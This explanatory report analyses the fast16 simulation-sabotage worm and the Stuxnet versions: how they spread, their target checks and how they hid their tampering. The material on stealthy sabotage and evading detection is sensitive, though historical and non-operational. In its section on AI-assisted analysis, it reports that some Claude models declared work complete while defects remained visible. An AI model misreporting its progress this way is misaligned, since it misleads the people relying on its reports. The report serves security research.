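The worm travelled as svcmgmt.exe, which looked like an ordinary Windows service (a program that runs in the background). SentinelLABS calls this file the carrier. Most of its instructions were encrypted scripts in Lua, a small programming language, so its developers could change the worm's behaviour without rebuilding the rest of the program. The carrier also contained a small library, which reported new network connections, and fast16.sys, the driver that did the sabotage. A driver runs inside the operating system, where it can change what other programs receive from the disk.

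The carrier could hold several spreading modules, which its developers called "wormlets", but the only known version contains just one. That module looked for other Windows 2000 and XP computers, copied the carrier to them through network file sharing, and started it there as a service, all using functions that Windows provides for administrators. SentinelLABS found that it relied on default or weak administrator passwords, and Symantec adds that it used the access rights of whoever was logged on. Unlike the contagion worm of 2002, it needed no software flaw, so patching would not have stopped it.

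SentinelLABS describes the small library as a minimal reporting channel for dial-up and early VPN connections, but Symantec concluded that it reported each shared folder the computer connected to back to the carrier, which gave the worm new targets. If Symantec is right, the worm found some of its targets much as a contagion worm would, from connections that people made anyway. It was not a contagion worm, though, because it also searched the network for every server and shared folder it could list.

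### Limits on where it spread

According to Symantec, the worm copied itself to a machine only after checking that machine's address. It compared the address with the ranges reserved for private networks and with the infected computer's own subnet, the block of neighbouring addresses on the same local network, and skipped machines that didn't qualify. Symantec concluded that the worm's creators meant it to spread throughout a target network but not beyond it.

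The address rule confines the worm but does not identify the target. Homes and offices everywhere use the same private address ranges, so the worm would have spread as readily in a bank as in a weapons laboratory, and somebody had to start it in the right place. In principle, an infected laptop carried to a second office could have started an outbreak there too. Still, the rule greatly reduces the number of vulnerable computers. In a laboratory with 200 computers, the worm can infect at most 200, however fast it spreads.

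The worm also slept for a preset time after each round of copying, then looked for more machines, until too many attempts failed or an outside condition stopped it. Neither analysis gives the length of the pause, so nobody can calculate K from them. On a network of a few hundred computers, the pause probably mattered less than the address rule, since a single round could reach most of the machines that would accept a copy.

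The worm searched each computer's settings for traces of 18 security products. If it found any, it did not install itself unless an operator forced the installation. Most of the products were personal firewalls, which could have alerted a user to unfamiliar network activity. SentinelLABS thinks the list shows which products the operators expected to find in their target networks.

### What the driver altered

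The driver loaded when the computer started and examined programs as Windows read them from the disk. It skipped any program that lacked a text marker typical of programs built with Intel's compiler. It compared the rest with 101 patterns of machine code, and when it found a match, it changed the code as Windows loaded it into memory.

SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for the same patterns to find out which programs the worm was meant to target. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest matches were in LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese model of water flow. SentinelLABS could not tell what the altered calculations represented.

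Within days, the researcher Ruben Santamarta had worked out how fast16 altered values in a simulation, but not what those values represented. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) describes code that did nothing until a quantity in the simulation had grown to five times its starting value. The code then left small values alone, lowered larger ones by a linear formula, and replaced the largest with a fixed value. Its settings included the numbers 60, 48 and 19, but Santamarta could not determine their unit. He guessed that the code distorted the strength of a simulated material.

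Symantec's analysis showed that the unit was grams per cubic centimetre. It confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and also identified AUTODYN, a similar program. fast16 tampered only with simulations that used certain mathematical models, nearly all of them for high explosives, and only once the density of the simulated material passed 30 g/cm³. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 g/cm³, which may explain the third of Santamarta's numbers. Symantec says that uranium can reach 30 g/cm³ only under the shock compression of an implosion device. An infected computer would therefore have simulated a car crash correctly.

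The worm could infect any unprotected Windows computer in the building, but it falsified results only on those that ran a particular kind of simulation in specific builds of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. Symantec counted nine or ten groups of rules, each for a different build.

Symantec's figures also show how large the errors were. In the main LS-DYNA rule, the stress in the material (in effect, its pressure) falls in a straight line from 100 percent of its true value at a density of 30 to 1 percent at 60. At a density ρ between those two points, the program therefore works with this share of the true value:

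f = 1 − 0.99 · (ρ − 30)/30

The share is about 90 percent at 33 g/cm³. The AUTODYN rules have different slopes, and the same calculation gives 73 to 94 percent at that density. Another rule cut an output to a tenth of its value in one step.

An expert might have noticed these errors. In Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thought engineers would probably not have found values 1 to 5 percent too low unusual. But under the LS-DYNA rule, the error passes 5 percent at a density of only 31.5. Symantec also points out that the driver changed single outputs without changing related ones, so an expert might have noticed that the results were inconsistent.

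### Why it had to reach every machine in one facility

An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer. If that computer is uninfected, the two answers will differ, which could expose the sabotage. SentinelLABS thinks fast16's developers added the worm so that every computer in the facility would give the same false answer. Spying software doesn't need to infect every computer, since one well-placed copy may collect everything its operators want.

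Copies outside the facility would not have helped the sabotage, because nobody outside it was running the targeted simulations, and the weapons work was presumably too secret to send elsewhere for checking. Each outside copy would also have raised the risk of discovery. The attackers therefore had reason to spread the worm widely inside the facility's network but not beyond it.

The check for security products worked against the first of these aims. If one computer in ten had a listed product and so stayed clean, repeating a calculation on a randomly chosen computer would give the true result one time in ten. Five such repeats would give at least one true result with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The worm's developers may have included the manual override for computers with a listed product.

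It is less clear what the engineers concluded from the false results. In April, SentinelLABS suggested that small systematic errors could slow research, degrade equipment, or even contribute to catastrophic damage. Albright doubts that faulty numbers ever reached real hardware. He thinks the engineers believed their simulated designs were failing and wasted time trying to fix them. Symantec leaves the question open. In its test, the tampered simulation showed the material compressing more than it should have, which would not obviously look like failure.

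Indirect evidence suggests that the users noticed something. The attackers seem to have added rules for a newer build of the software first and for an older build later. Symantec suggests that the engineers blamed the newer build for odd results and went back to the older one, and that the attackers then targeted that build too. If so, people noticed the effects of the sabotage but took them for a software fault, so the worm went undiscovered. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers.

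### From 2005 to 2026

The library's build date is 6 June 2005, the driver's is 19 July and the carrier's is 30 August. An author can forge such dates, but these are consistent with one another and with a worm made for Windows 2000 and XP.

The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had obtained hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a file listing driver names. The list was a guide for the agency's operators on what to do if they found another intruder's software on a computer they had entered. The note beside fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". The leak did not include fast16 itself.

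By then a copy had probably been in a public archive for six months. SentinelLABS wrote in April 2026 that somebody had uploaded the carrier "nearly a decade ago" to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Zero Day dates the upload to October 2017. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy, gives 2016, and the malware database MalwareBazaar lists the driver as first seen on 10 October 2016. That exact date makes 2016 better supported, although it is for the driver, and the carrier could have been uploaded separately.

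Zero Day suggests that one of the Shadow Brokers uploaded the file while the group was threatening to publish its collection. That fits 2016 at least as well as October 2017, because the group had already released the list by then. The 2016 date also means that the worm escaped public identification for at least nine and a half years, even if its developers forged all three build dates.

According to Zero Day, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelLABS found the sample in 2019. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher working with the company, tried for years to decipher it before succeeding with the help of AI. When they published, only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the carrier, and with limited confidence. A few days later, MalwareBazaar showed 11 of 36 engines flagging the driver.

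The concealment time is 20 years and 8 months, measured from the carrier's build date. For the first 11 years, no copy is known to have been in any public collection. A copy then lay unnoticed in an archive for two or three years, and a specialist had it for about seven more but could not explain it. The limits on spread can explain only the first period. The other two depended on how many suspicious files analysts had to deal with and how hard this one was to understand.

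The worm probably worked for only a few years, so for much of the two decades before it was identified there was little left to notice except a file in an archive. Its driver cannot run on Windows 7, released in 2009, or on any later version. Older computers stayed in service for some years, and Antiy says many in Iranian industry were still running in 2010. But each group of rules applied to one build of the simulation software, so upgrading to a build that no group covered would have ended the sabotage on that computer.

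### What remains an inference

Nobody has publicly identified a computer that fast16 infected in actual use, and the number of victims is unknown. Two pieces of evidence give good reason to think somebody used it. It appears on the NSA list, and the NSA would have had little reason to list a program that existed only in a laboratory. Its rules for successive builds also suggest that its developers kept up with a real user's software. Neither piece of evidence shows how many networks the worm entered or how long it stayed there.

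The evidence on who built the worm is weaker. The NSA list covered both friendly software and software from other countries, so the entry alone does not identify an author, though its relaxed wording suggests a friendly one. SentinelLABS also found markers from an old Unix version-control system, which it associates with long-serving engineers in government or military work. Zero Day concludes that the United States, Israel or another ally probably built the worm.

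Iran is the most likely target. Academic publications show that people there used both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time, and Albright cites the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the worm's authors would have needed. Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain Iran was the target, but Albright, whom it quotes, does not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. A 2007 US intelligence assessment concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the build dates, but Israeli and German intelligence agencies believed that the work had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a small scale, mainly as computer simulation, which would have made simulations the obvious target.

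Some accounts leave out these doubts. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), a blog post published before Symantec's analysis, called the worm "probably US in origin" and stated as fact that it was used against Iran.

### Antiy's objections

Antiy responded within days of the SentinelLABS report, praising the technical work and itself blaming the United States for fast16. It rightly objects to the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Five years is the time between fast16's build date and Stuxnet's exposure in 2010, but Stuxnet had been in use for years by then, and preparations for it went back to 2005. Symantec puts the gap at about two years, and Zero Day calls the two operations contemporaneous.

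Antiy's larger charge is that the publication was psychological warfare. The report came out at a time of high tension between the United States, Israel and Iran, and one of its authors described the sabotage as a nightmare. Antiy argues that the purpose was to convince American adversaries that they could not defend themselves, citing SentinelOne's government contracts and staff with government ties. The publication may well have had some of that effect. Zero Day observed that the news would remind Iranian engineers that digital sabotage could reach any part of their programme. But timing and contracts are weak evidence of intent. A political motive would not make the analysis wrong either, since SentinelLABS published the files' digital fingerprints and its search rules, and Symantec reached its own findings from the code.

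Later work has superseded parts of Antiy's account. Antiy treated LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID as three deliberate targets and inferred a plan to damage nuclear engineering, buildings and water systems. SentinelLABS had called them only possible targets, and it now attributes the matches in PKPM and MOHID to loosely written patterns. Antiy also wrote that the changes were often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, but Symantec found reductions that could reach 99 percent.

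### Whether AI can repeat the analysis

Understanding fast16 took Kamluk three weeks of full-time work. He also had five AI models of early 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, investigate the sample without help. At best they classified it as a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence, a mistake most human analysts had also made at first. When they assisted an analyst, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reduced the work to 8 to 10 hours, and a less experienced analyst could do it.

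In July 2026 SentinelLABS published *Sol Searching*, a test of whether newer models could carry out the whole investigation. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reproduces its account. Each model received the carrier, a professional tool for analysing machine code, a written method and a workspace with no internet access. In the first of eight stages, it had to find the hidden components, label their code so that a person could check the work, and explain the driver's rules. In later stages it received copies of LS-DYNA, PKPM, MOHID and AUTODYN, and then the published reports on the case, which it had to check against its own evidence. In the last stage, after writing a full report, it received new AUTODYN files that could overturn its conclusions.

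OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of its three runs. GPT-5.5 sometimes worked for a day or two without interruption but never finished the first stage. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but tended to declare work complete while it still had visible defects. In its single run, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, lost 113 functions it had been labelling and had to restore them from a backup.

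Sol made serious mistakes too. It found that some of the driver's rules matched PKPM and MOHID, and proposed that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility tool. It then checked whether the matches together made a working change in each program. They did in LS-DYNA but produced only scattered fragments in the other two, so Sol withdrew the idea and corrected the work that depended on it. SentinelLABS had noticed the same matches early in its investigation and thought that Sol found better grounds for dismissing them.

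People helped with these runs by deciding when to release new evidence, approving the work of the first stage before a model could continue, and pointing out important blind spots. SentinelLABS also ran each model only a few times. The isolated workspace kept the models off the internet, but they might have learned about the case in training, since it had been public since April. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement for a webinar in September, gives a different count, with two of six model families completing the test. It also mentions a run in which an automated check reported no failures although the conclusion was wrong.

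A model as capable as Sol could probably have shortened the seven years in which Guerrero-Saade had the file but could not explain it. The earlier delay is a different problem, because SentinelLABS gave the models a file it already knew was important. On VirusTotal, the same file was one of a vast number and had triggered only one weak alert.

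## Stuxnet 0.5: the early version that spread through project files alone

fast16 falsified calculations about uranium. Stuxnet, a worm from the same years, attacked the machines that enriched it. Antivirus companies found Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, by which time aggressive later versions had spread around the world. An older and quieter version became public only on 26 February 2013, when McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, a report for Symantec, described a sample with the internal version number 0.5. It is the earliest version anyone has recovered, and it shares part of its code base with the spying program Flame.

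### The plant and its controllers

Natanz, in central Iran, enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, tall cylinders whose rotors turn about 63,000 times a minute. Each centrifuge separates very little, so Iran connected them in groups of 164, called cascades, and arranged each cascade in 15 stages that pass gas to one another. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers without screens or keyboards, run the valves and motors. Engineers write a PLC's program on an ordinary Windows computer and then load it onto the PLC. Stuxnet attacked Siemens PLCs, which engineers program with Siemens software called Step 7.

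Iran's centrifuges followed an old European design and broke often. Control-systems specialist Ralph Langner explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran could build them faster than they broke, and kept the plant running with a protection system that closed the valves around any malfunctioning centrifuge. Large Siemens 417 PLCs ran this system, each handling up to six cascades. Stuxnet 0.5 attacked the centrifuges by manipulating the system's valves.

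### How it spread

Engineers keep a PLC's program, and the list of equipment it controls, in a set of files called a Step 7 project. When somebody plugged a removable drive into an infected computer, the worm infected any Step 7 project archives on the drive. It also infected archives on the computer's disk, which people might later email to colleagues. When another engineer opened an infected project in Step 7, the worm installed itself on that engineer's computer too.

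Stuxnet 0.5 could spread only through Step 7 project files. It relied on a flaw in Step 7, but McDonald and colleagues found that it exploited no flaws in Microsoft's software, so keeping Windows fully patched would not have stopped it. Later versions exploited several Microsoft flaws.

This version looks more like a virus than a worm under the definitions of Weaver and colleagues, because somebody had to open an infected file. But nobody had to trick engineers into doing so, since they open project files as part of their job. It resembled the contagion worm of 2002 in relying on users' normal activity.

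Stuxnet 0.5 could infect only computers with Step 7, so an infected drive did nothing in a home computer. Langner writes that an infected project looked much like a legitimate one, or at worst a pirated copy. The only oddity was the missing copyright notice and licence terms. But factories all over the world use Step 7, so this requirement did not confine the worm to Iran, or even to the nuclear industry.

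### The target check

Stuxnet 0.5 infected any Step 7 project it could reach and had nothing like fast16's address rule. Its target check controlled only whether it sabotaged the PLC.

The worm first checked that the PLC was a 417, then read the labels that the plant's engineers had given to each device in the project. A label such as PV-A21-8-160 stood for a valve in module A21, cascade 8, at centrifuge 160. The module had to be one of A21 to A28, and public descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28. The worm allowed for up to 18 cascades in a module, each with 163 or 164 centrifuge valves (strictly, sets of three valves that open and close together). It also had a table of the expected number of centrifuges in each of the 15 stages, from 2 in the first to 24 in the tenth.

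Symantec explains that the worm counted the devices that fitted the expected layout, rather than relying on any single label, and put its attack code on the PLC only if the count passed a threshold. It also rated the cascades and chose the six with the highest ratings. Whenever an engineer loaded new code onto the PLC, the worm repeated the check in case the layout had changed.

A brewery that used Step 7 could therefore have carried the worm for years without any valve malfunctioning, which removed one of the most common reasons to investigate. The check also hid the sabotage from analysts who didn't have a project laid out like Natanz. Once analysts could read the code, though, the labels became some of the best evidence of the target. Later versions lacked this part of the code, and Symantec could not fully describe the valve attack until it had version 0.5.

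### A month of waiting, then two hours of sabotage

On a PLC that passed the check, the attack code first waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days. The valves had to stay unchanged through 300 successive readings, and most pressures had to be in the expected range. Every cascade had to be either shut down or at least three days into a run. The code also required either one cascade to have run for more than 35 days or all the cascades to have run for a combined total of more than 297 days.

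It then recorded the plant's normal readings once a second for 21 seconds and played them back to the monitoring system while it closed valves. In each of the six cascades it shut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges, but none in the tenth stage, where fresh gas enters. Gas kept flowing in and the pressure rose, while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. The attack continued until the pressure near the inlet reached about five times normal, or for about two hours at most. Finally the code opened most of another set of valves, blocked changes for seven minutes, and went back to waiting.

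At five times the normal pressure, the gas could begin to freeze onto the spinning rotor and throw it off balance, which explains the factor of five. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates that the normal pressure at the rotor wall is 20 to 30 torr and that the gas turns solid at about 130 torr at room temperature. Five times the normal pressure is 100 to 150 torr, a range that includes that threshold.

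Analysts disagreed about the valves that the code opened at the end. McDonald and colleagues thought the valves controlled the flow into and out of each stage. The Langner Group argued from photographs of the Natanz control room that the first fifteen were relief valves, which let excess pressure escape. The institute also thought most of them led to the pipe used to empty a cascade. If that is right, the last step released the pressure and limited the damage.

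That would fit other signs of restraint. Langner points out that the attackers could have let the pressure build until hundreds of centrifuges failed at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the aim was to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during an attack. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that an attack that spared the tenth stage could destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or 18 percent. Centrifuges at the plant broke all the time, so ordinary failure would have been an obvious explanation for such losses.

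### From 2005 to 2013

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | The attackers register the control servers |
| 15 November 2007 | Somebody submits a sample to a public scanning service |
| 11 January 2009 | The worm stops contacting its servers |
| 4 July 2009 | The worm stops spreading |
| Summer 2010 | Antivirus companies find the later versions |
| 26 February 2013 | Symantec identifies version 0.5 publicly |

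Stuxnet 0.5 stayed hidden for at least five years and three months, counting from the sample of November 2007. Nobody knows when the attackers first released it, and the build dates in its files don't help because most fall around 2001 and look false. Counting from the registration of the servers gives seven years and three months, but the worm may not have been running yet when the servers were registered.

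Defenders had a copy for all of those five years. Langner identifies the scanning service as VirusTotal and says no antivirus company understood the file at the time. He thinks recognising it in 2007 would have taken extreme effort by somebody specifically looking for an attack on industrial controllers, which hardly anyone then imagined.

The Stuxnet family was public knowledge for the last two and a half of the five years that version 0.5 went unidentified. The family was discovered about two years and eight months after the first sample. After that, according to Jewish Journal, version 0.5 was one of thousands of Stuxnet samples that Symantec had recovered from infected machines, and Symantec's analysts had not yet noticed that it was different. Langner doubts that anybody would have found it without its more conspicuous successor.

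After the first stop date, 11 January 2009, infected computers no longer reported to the servers, so they no longer produced internet traffic that a firewall might log. The worm kept spreading without that contact for nearly six months, until the July stop date ended new infections. The attackers had built the first of the later versions twelve days earlier. The sabotage probably continued after July, because Langner found nothing in Stuxnet that could remove its code from a PLC. A PLC infected before then could presumably have continued its monthly cycle.

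Unlike Code Red and Welchia, Stuxnet 0.5 reached its kill date before anyone had discovered it, and the kill date must have removed some chances of discovery. It is impossible to say how many, since nobody had noticed the worm in the previous 20 months either.

### Signs that nobody followed up

Each new copy of version 0.5 reported its infection to one of four control servers and asked for updates. The servers' home pages posed as an internet advertising agency. To update computers without internet access, the worm tried to contact every machine on the local network, looking for other copies to pass updates to. A monitor that watched for unfamiliar connections inside the network might have caught these attempts. The worm also checked for a long list of firewalls and antivirus programs, and held back some of its components if it found one.

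The most visible sign of infection came twenty days after installation, when one component deliberately crashed Windows, forcing the computer to restart. McDonald and colleagues give no reason for this. Crashes had drawn attention to earlier worms, but here each installation caused only one, and the engineer had little reason to connect it to a project opened nearly three weeks before. Computers infected on different days also crashed on different days. Nobody is publicly known to have traced such a crash to the worm.

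Copies of the worm also remained after the kill date. In 2013 Symantec reported that over the previous year it had still detected a small number of dormant infections worldwide, all of them files inside Step 7 projects. According to Softpedia, 47 percent were in Iran, 21 percent in the United States and 9 percent in Italy. These locations are a poor guide to where the worm had been active, because the total was small, it covers only computers that Symantec's software monitored, and people may have copied old projects from one country to another after the worm stopped spreading.

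### How far it got, and whether it worked

Nobody knows how many computers version 0.5 reached, because there are no figures for how often engineers exchanged projects. Suppose a single computer carried the worm on 15 November 2007 and nobody ever removed a copy. If each infected computer infected one more every four months, about 130 would have been infected by the kill date. At one every two months, the total would have been about 18,000. McDonald and colleagues say there were other versions, which nobody has recovered.

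The worm may not have needed to spread by itself to reach Natanz. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has published two accounts of how it got in. In the earlier one, summarised in NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence brought the worm into the plant on a USB stick around September 2007. In the later one, summarised in Aksunger's *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (2024), a Dutch engineer installed equipment containing the malware in 2007. Cyber Daily says the equipment was water pumps. No government had taken responsibility for Stuxnet by 2013, but ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013) cites a New York Times report that the United States and Israel were behind it.

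The code fits delivery by USB stick better than delivery by pump. The worm travels in project files, so a pump would be an odd carrier unless it came with a controller and the files to program it. Both accounts depend on de Volkskrant's reporting on secret operations, but in both, a person carried the worm into the plant in 2007. If that is right, the worm's ability to copy itself mattered mainly for moving between computers inside the plant, or for reaching the plant again later.

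It is just as unclear whether the sabotage worked. The institute looked for traces of it in reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited Natanz. The plant used more gas than its output should have required during most of 2007 and again from late 2008 into 2009. In the second period, the average output per centrifuge also fell sharply, while the number of centrifuges stayed about the same. Up to 20 percent of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's early days, close to the 18 percent that the institute had calculated for an attack.

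The evidence from 2007 is weaker than the evidence from late 2008. If the worm arrived in September 2007 and waited about a month, it cannot have caused losses earlier that year. The drop in late 2008 fits the dates better, but Iran had many other problems with its centrifuges. The institute called its conclusion preliminary and mentioned incompetence as another possible cause of the early crashes.

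The attackers later switched from attacking valves to changing the speed of the rotors, and their reason is also unclear. McDonald and colleagues take the switch as a sign that version 0.5 had not fully met the attackers' goals. Langner allows that the valve attack may have achieved nothing, or that somebody simply wanted to try something new. He also notes that the attack depended on so many details of the plant that almost any change to the layout could have made it useless. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades.

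## Stuxnet 1.x: infection limits, target checks and a kill date that did not keep it secret

The attackers built the later versions of Stuxnet, which analysts call 1.x, in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. These versions caused the worldwide outbreak, although they too had a kill date and several limits on how they spread. The fullest description is Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (version 1.4, 2011), which focuses on the March 2010 version.

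### What changed after version 0.5

Versions 1.x no longer needed Step 7 and could infect most Windows computers of the time. They still spread in Step 7 projects, but they also copied themselves to removable drives, shared folders, and other computers on the local network through flaws in Windows. They could also enter servers running WinCC, the Siemens software for monitoring a plant, with a password Siemens had built into the product.

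McDonald and colleagues list one exploited flaw in version 0.5, five in the June 2009 version and seven in each of the 2010 versions, counting the built-in password. Four of the seven were zero-days in Windows, meaning flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Two of these helped the worm reach new computers, and the other two gave it full control of a computer it had already entered. Not all four were secret, since the security magazine Hakin9 had published details of the flaw in the Windows printing service in April 2009, and another malicious program had used the flaw in shortcut files as early as November 2008.

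The June 2009 version relied on AutoRun, a Windows feature that starts a program from a drive. The 2010 versions used the shortcut flaw instead, so the worm ran when a user simply viewed the contents of an infected drive. These versions also hid their files on the drive, and their drivers carried a valid digital signature from the hardware maker Realtek, so Windows treated them as legitimate. Analysts later found a related driver with the signature of another company, JMicron. The two companies had offices close together, and Symantec suggested that someone might have broken into both and stolen the signing certificates.

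Langner inferred from the new ways of spreading that the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant, or that their new target was a system installed by people they could not reach.

| | Version 0.5 | Versions 1.x |
|---|---|---|
| Computers it could infect | Those with Step 7 | Most Windows computers |
| Ways of spreading | Step 7 projects | Step 7 projects, removable drives, local networks |
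| Exploited flaws | 1 | 5 to 7 |
| PLC attacked | Siemens 417 | Siemens 315-2 |
| Sabotage | Closing valves | Changing rotor speeds |
| Kill date | 4 July 2009 | 24 June 2012 |
| Time hidden | At least 5 years and 3 months | About a year |

### The limits on its spread

The worm deleted its files from a drive once that drive had infected three computers. An infected computer copied the worm to drives only during the first 21 days after its own infection. The worm also skipped drives that had little free space or held fewer than three files.

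On networks, the worm attacked only computers it could reach locally, whereas Code Red had tried random internet addresses. It stopped using the printing flaw on 1 June 2011, and it used an older flaw in Windows file sharing only on computers whose antivirus data dated from before 2009. Another worm, Downadup, had already made the older flaw notorious, so up-to-date security software might have recognised the attack.

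The worm also exited without installing itself if it found a certain number in the Windows settings. Symantec thought this might be a "do not infect" marker.

The kill date for versions 1.x was 24 June 2012, three years after the first infection. The worm checked the date before installing itself on a computer and again before infecting a drive. Version 0.5 had reached its own kill date undiscovered, but analysts found versions 1.x two years and a week before their kill date, so it did not help keep them secret.

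### Why three computers per drive was no limit on the total

The three-computer rule limited each drive, but the worm had no limit on how many drives a computer could infect. Let d be the average number of drives that one computer infects during its 21 days. Each drive infects at most three computers, so the reproduction number from drives alone is at most

R = 3d

An outbreak that spreads only by drives is certain to die out if d is no more than one third. It might be that low in an office where people seldom share files by drive, but engineers who program isolated machines use drives all the time.

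As an illustration, suppose that each infected computer infects one drive and each drive infects three new computers. Then R is 3, and after ten generations the newest generation alone has

3¹⁰ = 59,049 infections

Including the earlier generations, the total is about 89,000. An outbreak that starts with ten computers, as this one apparently did, reaches a total of about 98,000 in only eight generations. The real outbreak did not follow this pattern, because many drives must have reached fewer than three new computers and the worm also spread over networks. The rule may have helped in another way, since a drive that cleans itself leaves less for an investigator to find.

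The 21-day rule was weak for a similar reason. Each newly infected computer had its own 21 days, so a chain of infections could continue as long as someone plugged a fresh drive into each computer within that time. After 21 days, a computer could still infect others over the network or through Step 7 projects. The rule would have mattered most on an isolated computer that rarely had drives plugged into it. The worm would have been less likely to spread from that computer, but just as likely to reach it.

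Although the worm was confined to local networks, it could still spread between organisations. In Langner's example, a contractor who works at Natanz also works for a cement plant and connects an infected laptop to the plant's network. Other contractors connect their laptops there and carry the worm to their own clients. Eventually it reaches a company that has linked offices on different continents through a VPN, an encrypted connection that makes distant computers behave as if they were on one network. fast16 also kept to local addresses, but it was meant for a weapons programme whose computers presumably had few such links to the outside.

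### A target check that governed only the damage

Versions 1.x infected computers that had nothing to do with uranium, but they sabotaged only PLCs that passed a detailed check. On a computer with the Siemens software, the worm looked every 15 minutes for a 315-2, a smaller PLC than the 417 that version 0.5 attacked. The PLC had to use a certain communications module and at least 33 frequency converters from two makers, Fararo Paya in Tehran and Vacon in Finland. A frequency converter sets a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current.

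If the PLC passed, the worm wrote its attack code to it. That code monitored the motors and began the sabotage only if they ran at between 807 and 1,210 Hz (cycles per second), or about 48,000 to 73,000 turns a minute. The centrifuges at Natanz ran at 63,000. Water systems and gas pipelines also use frequency converters, so one of them might have passed the first part of the check. The worm would then have altered its PLC, but pumps that never reached such speeds would not have triggered the sabotage.

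The code counted readings in the expected range, up to 60 a minute. Its counter began at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104, which takes at least

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136)/60 ≈ 18,533 minutes, or about 13 days

After another two hours the code raised the frequency to 1,410 Hz, or 84,600 turns a minute, for 15 minutes. It then let the plant run normally and counted again, this time from zero, which took nearly 27 days. The second attack lasted 50 minutes. It slowed the motors almost to a stop, at 2 Hz, then brought them back up to 1,064 Hz. The two attacks then alternated, about a month apart.

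Langner doubts that the first attack would have broken all the rotors, since the attackers planned a second one a month later. Slowing the rotors down and speeding them up again was dangerous because they vibrate at certain speeds, and a rotor can break each time it passes through one of them. As with version 0.5, the attackers seem to have wanted the losses to look like bad engineering.

This attack was easier to notice than the valve attack. Langner points out that workers in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The worm also stopped the PLC's normal program during each attack. An infected WinCC computer queried the PLC every five seconds, and a specialist who recorded that traffic could not have missed it.

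Analysts disagree about how the worm hid the speed changes from operators. Symantec wrote that it recorded normal speeds and played them back during an attack, while Langner says that only the valve attack replayed recorded readings. During the speed attack, he says, the PLC's memory stopped updating, so a display would have kept showing the last normal speed. The screens would have looked much the same in either case, because a centrifuge's speed hardly changes in normal operation.

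The target check did not slow the worm's spread. As with version 0.5, it prevented physical damage outside the target, but computers elsewhere still carried the worm and could malfunction because of it.

### Ten infections at five companies

The spread of Stuxnet is unusually well documented because every copy recorded the name, network and infection time of each computer it had passed through. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 different samples, which together recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

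Symantec did not name the five, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified them from more than 2,000 samples. Four of them, Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed, worked in industrial automation. The fifth used the network name Kala. Kaspersky thought it was most probably Kala Electric, the main maker of Iran's centrifuges, but could not rule out another company, Kala Naft.

| Version built | Companies infected first | First infection | Days until 17 June 2010 |
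|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2009 | Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda, Control-Gostar Jahed | 23 June 2009 | 359 |
| 1 March 2010 | Behpajooh | 23 March 2010 | 86 |
| 14 April 2010 | Foolad Technic, Kala, Behpajooh | 26 April 2010 | 52 |

The computers at Natanz had no internet connection. The attackers probably chose these firms because their employees could unknowingly carry the worm into the plant, according to Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an extract from a 2014 book.

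Some of the infections suggest how the attackers delivered the worm. At Kala, three computers were infected on the same day, and Symantec believed that somebody had plugged one USB drive into all three. If so, the drive reached its limit of three infections there. The first infection, at Foolad Technic, came only 12 hours after the attackers built the worm, which Kaspersky thought was too little time to get a drive to the company. But Symantec warned that wrong clocks or time zone differences could have affected any of the recorded times, so the 12-hour interval may be inaccurate.

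The March 2010 version accounts for 69 percent of the logged infections, and all of that version's infections began with one computer at Behpajooh. On 24 April the worm spread from Behpajooh to a network called MSCCO, which Kaspersky said most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh had many computers and dealt with dozens of other companies. From there the worm reached thousands of computers within two or three months, including some at Russian and Belarusian companies by July.

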